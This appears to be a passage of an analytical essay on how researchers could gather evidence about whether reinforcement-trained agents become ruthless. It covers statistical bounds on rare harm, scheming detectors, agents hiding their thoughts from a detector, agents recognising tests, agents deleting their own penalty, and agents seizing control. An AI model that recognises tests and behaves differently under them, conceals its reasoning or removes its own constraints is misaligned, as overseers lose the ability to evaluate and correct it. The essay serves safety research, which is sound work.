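Suppose an agent never harms the neighbor in 1,000 independent runs. If its true rate of harm is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives r = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3 percent, which is the upper limit on the rate at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, an agent with a million similar opportunities would still harm others about 3,000 times. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million runs without harm.

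The bound also covers only the tested conditions. An agent might harm people only when it could permanently escape punishment. If the simulation never included such a situation, even a billion runs would not show how the agent would act in one.

Runs that share a history are not independent either. Azarm and colleagues tested 2,800 tasks but gave ten in each conversation, for a total of 280 conversations. Dividing these evenly among seven models and four conditions gives ten conversations per combination. If a model does nothing wrong in ten independent conversations, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its rate of misbehavior per conversation is about 26 percent.

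The judges' mistakes also distort the measured rate of harmful runs. If judges that flag 90 percent of harmful runs and 3 percent of harmless ones flag 5 percent of all runs, the true rate of harmful runs is (5 − 3)/(90 − 3), or about 2.3 percent.

A thousand runs of one agent also can't establish what its training recipe usually produces, which is what Byrnes's claim is about. To establish that, researchers must repeat the training from different random starting points. If five training runs produced no ruthless agents, up to 45 percent of the agents from that recipe could still be ruthless, at the same level of confidence. Lowering that upper limit below 5 percent takes 59 training runs without a ruthless agent. This is affordable for small agents but not for the largest models, so researchers may know a great deal about one large model but very little about the recipe that produced it.

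### Evidence from inside the agent

One commenter told Byrnes that people overseeing an AI would have a big advantage over people judging each other, because they could study its internal workings, see everything it did and run counterfactual experiments. Byrnes replied that researchers with a reliable scheming detector would certainly find scheming. He said they could then retrain the AI and get the same result, or train it against the detector and teach it to hide its thoughts.

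Byrnes's reply is about whether interpretability could fix a ruthless agent. A reliable detector of scheming would be extremely valuable as evidence, because he predicts that it would find scheming in agents that could benefit from it. Finding none in such agents would seriously weaken his argument.

Researchers might be able to measure concern directly in a planning agent by giving its critic two descriptions of the next morning that differ only in whether the neighbor is lying on the ice, then comparing the values it assigns. If the neighbor's injury would lead to an angry owner and fewer button presses, researchers would have to keep those consequences the same in both descriptions. The agent would have less opportunity to fake concern because the test doesn't require it to act.

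It is hard to find which part of the agent's network represents the neighbor. Byrnes imagines a world model with 10 million unlabeled concepts and a billion connections, where a plan is a list of a few thousand of those concepts. He asked another commenter how anyone could tell from such a list whether the plan would kill 200 million people. The problem is easier in a small simulation, because researchers know when the neighbor has fallen and can look for what changes inside the agent. They could then check their method on agents given an artificial conscience, a penalty of known size for hurting the neighbor. If the penalty was 2 and the method recovered a value near 2, they would have some reason to trust it on agents whose concern for the neighbor was unknown.

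### What theory could add

Byrnes gives three reasons to expect ruthlessness, which he calls the training argument, the external competition argument and the internal competition argument. He considers all three "directionally valid" but none "an airtight proof", and thinks the training argument is the strongest.

A useful theorem would derive an agent's goals from its training instead of assuming how likely each goal is. In the small critic described earlier, about 14 undetected violations moved half of the value from following a rule to appearing to follow it. A general theorem might predict how that number changes as agents acquire richer concepts and plan further ahead. Experimenters could check its predictions on agents of several sizes. If the predictions were correct at each size, the theorem would be a better guide to larger agents than a curve fitted to the same data, because it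 would also explain the trend.

A proof that a particular reward function produces concern for others could also support the other side. It would have to cover agents that can change their own reward functions. Byrnes points out that in most model-based designs, a part of the reward function that has never been triggered doesn't influence the agent's goals. A sufficiently smart agent might therefore delete a penalty for hurting people before ever incurring it.

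To test whether an agent cares about the neighbor or only dislikes the penalty, researchers could let an agent that has experienced the penalty switch it off for good. An agent that only dislikes the penalty should accept, since it could then pour water on the steps without being penalized, but one that cares about the neighbor should refuse if it predicts that it would otherwise hurt him later. If agents trained with some reward function refused reliably, even when accepting would bring them more reward, that would be much better evidence of concern than good behavior while the penalty was active.

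### Agents too capable to test

Byrnes's claim is about agents that could take over the world, and nobody can safely give such an agent a real opportunity to do so. A fake opportunity won't expose a ruthless agent that recognizes the test and waits.

Trends in harm are hard to interpret if some agents can recognize a test and behave better during it. Suppose the rate of harm is 5 percent in the weakest agents, 20 percent in stronger ones, 40 percent in stronger ones still, and 10 percent in the strongest. The strongest agents may have developed some concern for others, or they may have begun to recognize the test. Researchers could separately measure how well each agent distinguishes tests from records of real work. If harm fell just as this ability improved, the fall would not be good evidence of concern.

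Researchers could also monitor an agent's small choices in real work, where there is no test for it to recognize, such as whether a coding agent quietly cancels a stranger's computing job to finish its own sooner. But an agent that gives up a little reward to spare someone might still sacrifice that person for permanent control of its reward.

The best remaining check is to forecast how agents will behave at each level of capability from how they behave at lower levels. If one side correctly predicted several levels in advance, its prediction for the next would deserve more trust. But even a side that had always been right could be wrong about the level where an agent first has a realistic chance of taking control, because no earlier agent would have faced that choice.

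Researchers also don't know how many levels they would get to test. One commenter expected a new kind of AI to take several years to go from noticeable to superintelligent, which would give companies and watchdogs time to find and fix its mistakes. Byrnes thinks an AI able to do everything a smart adult can do over months or years would already amount to superintelligence, or be at most a year or two away from it, because its owners could run a million cooperating copies. If he is right, researchers might get to check only one or two forecasts between the first agent with human abilities and the first that could take control.
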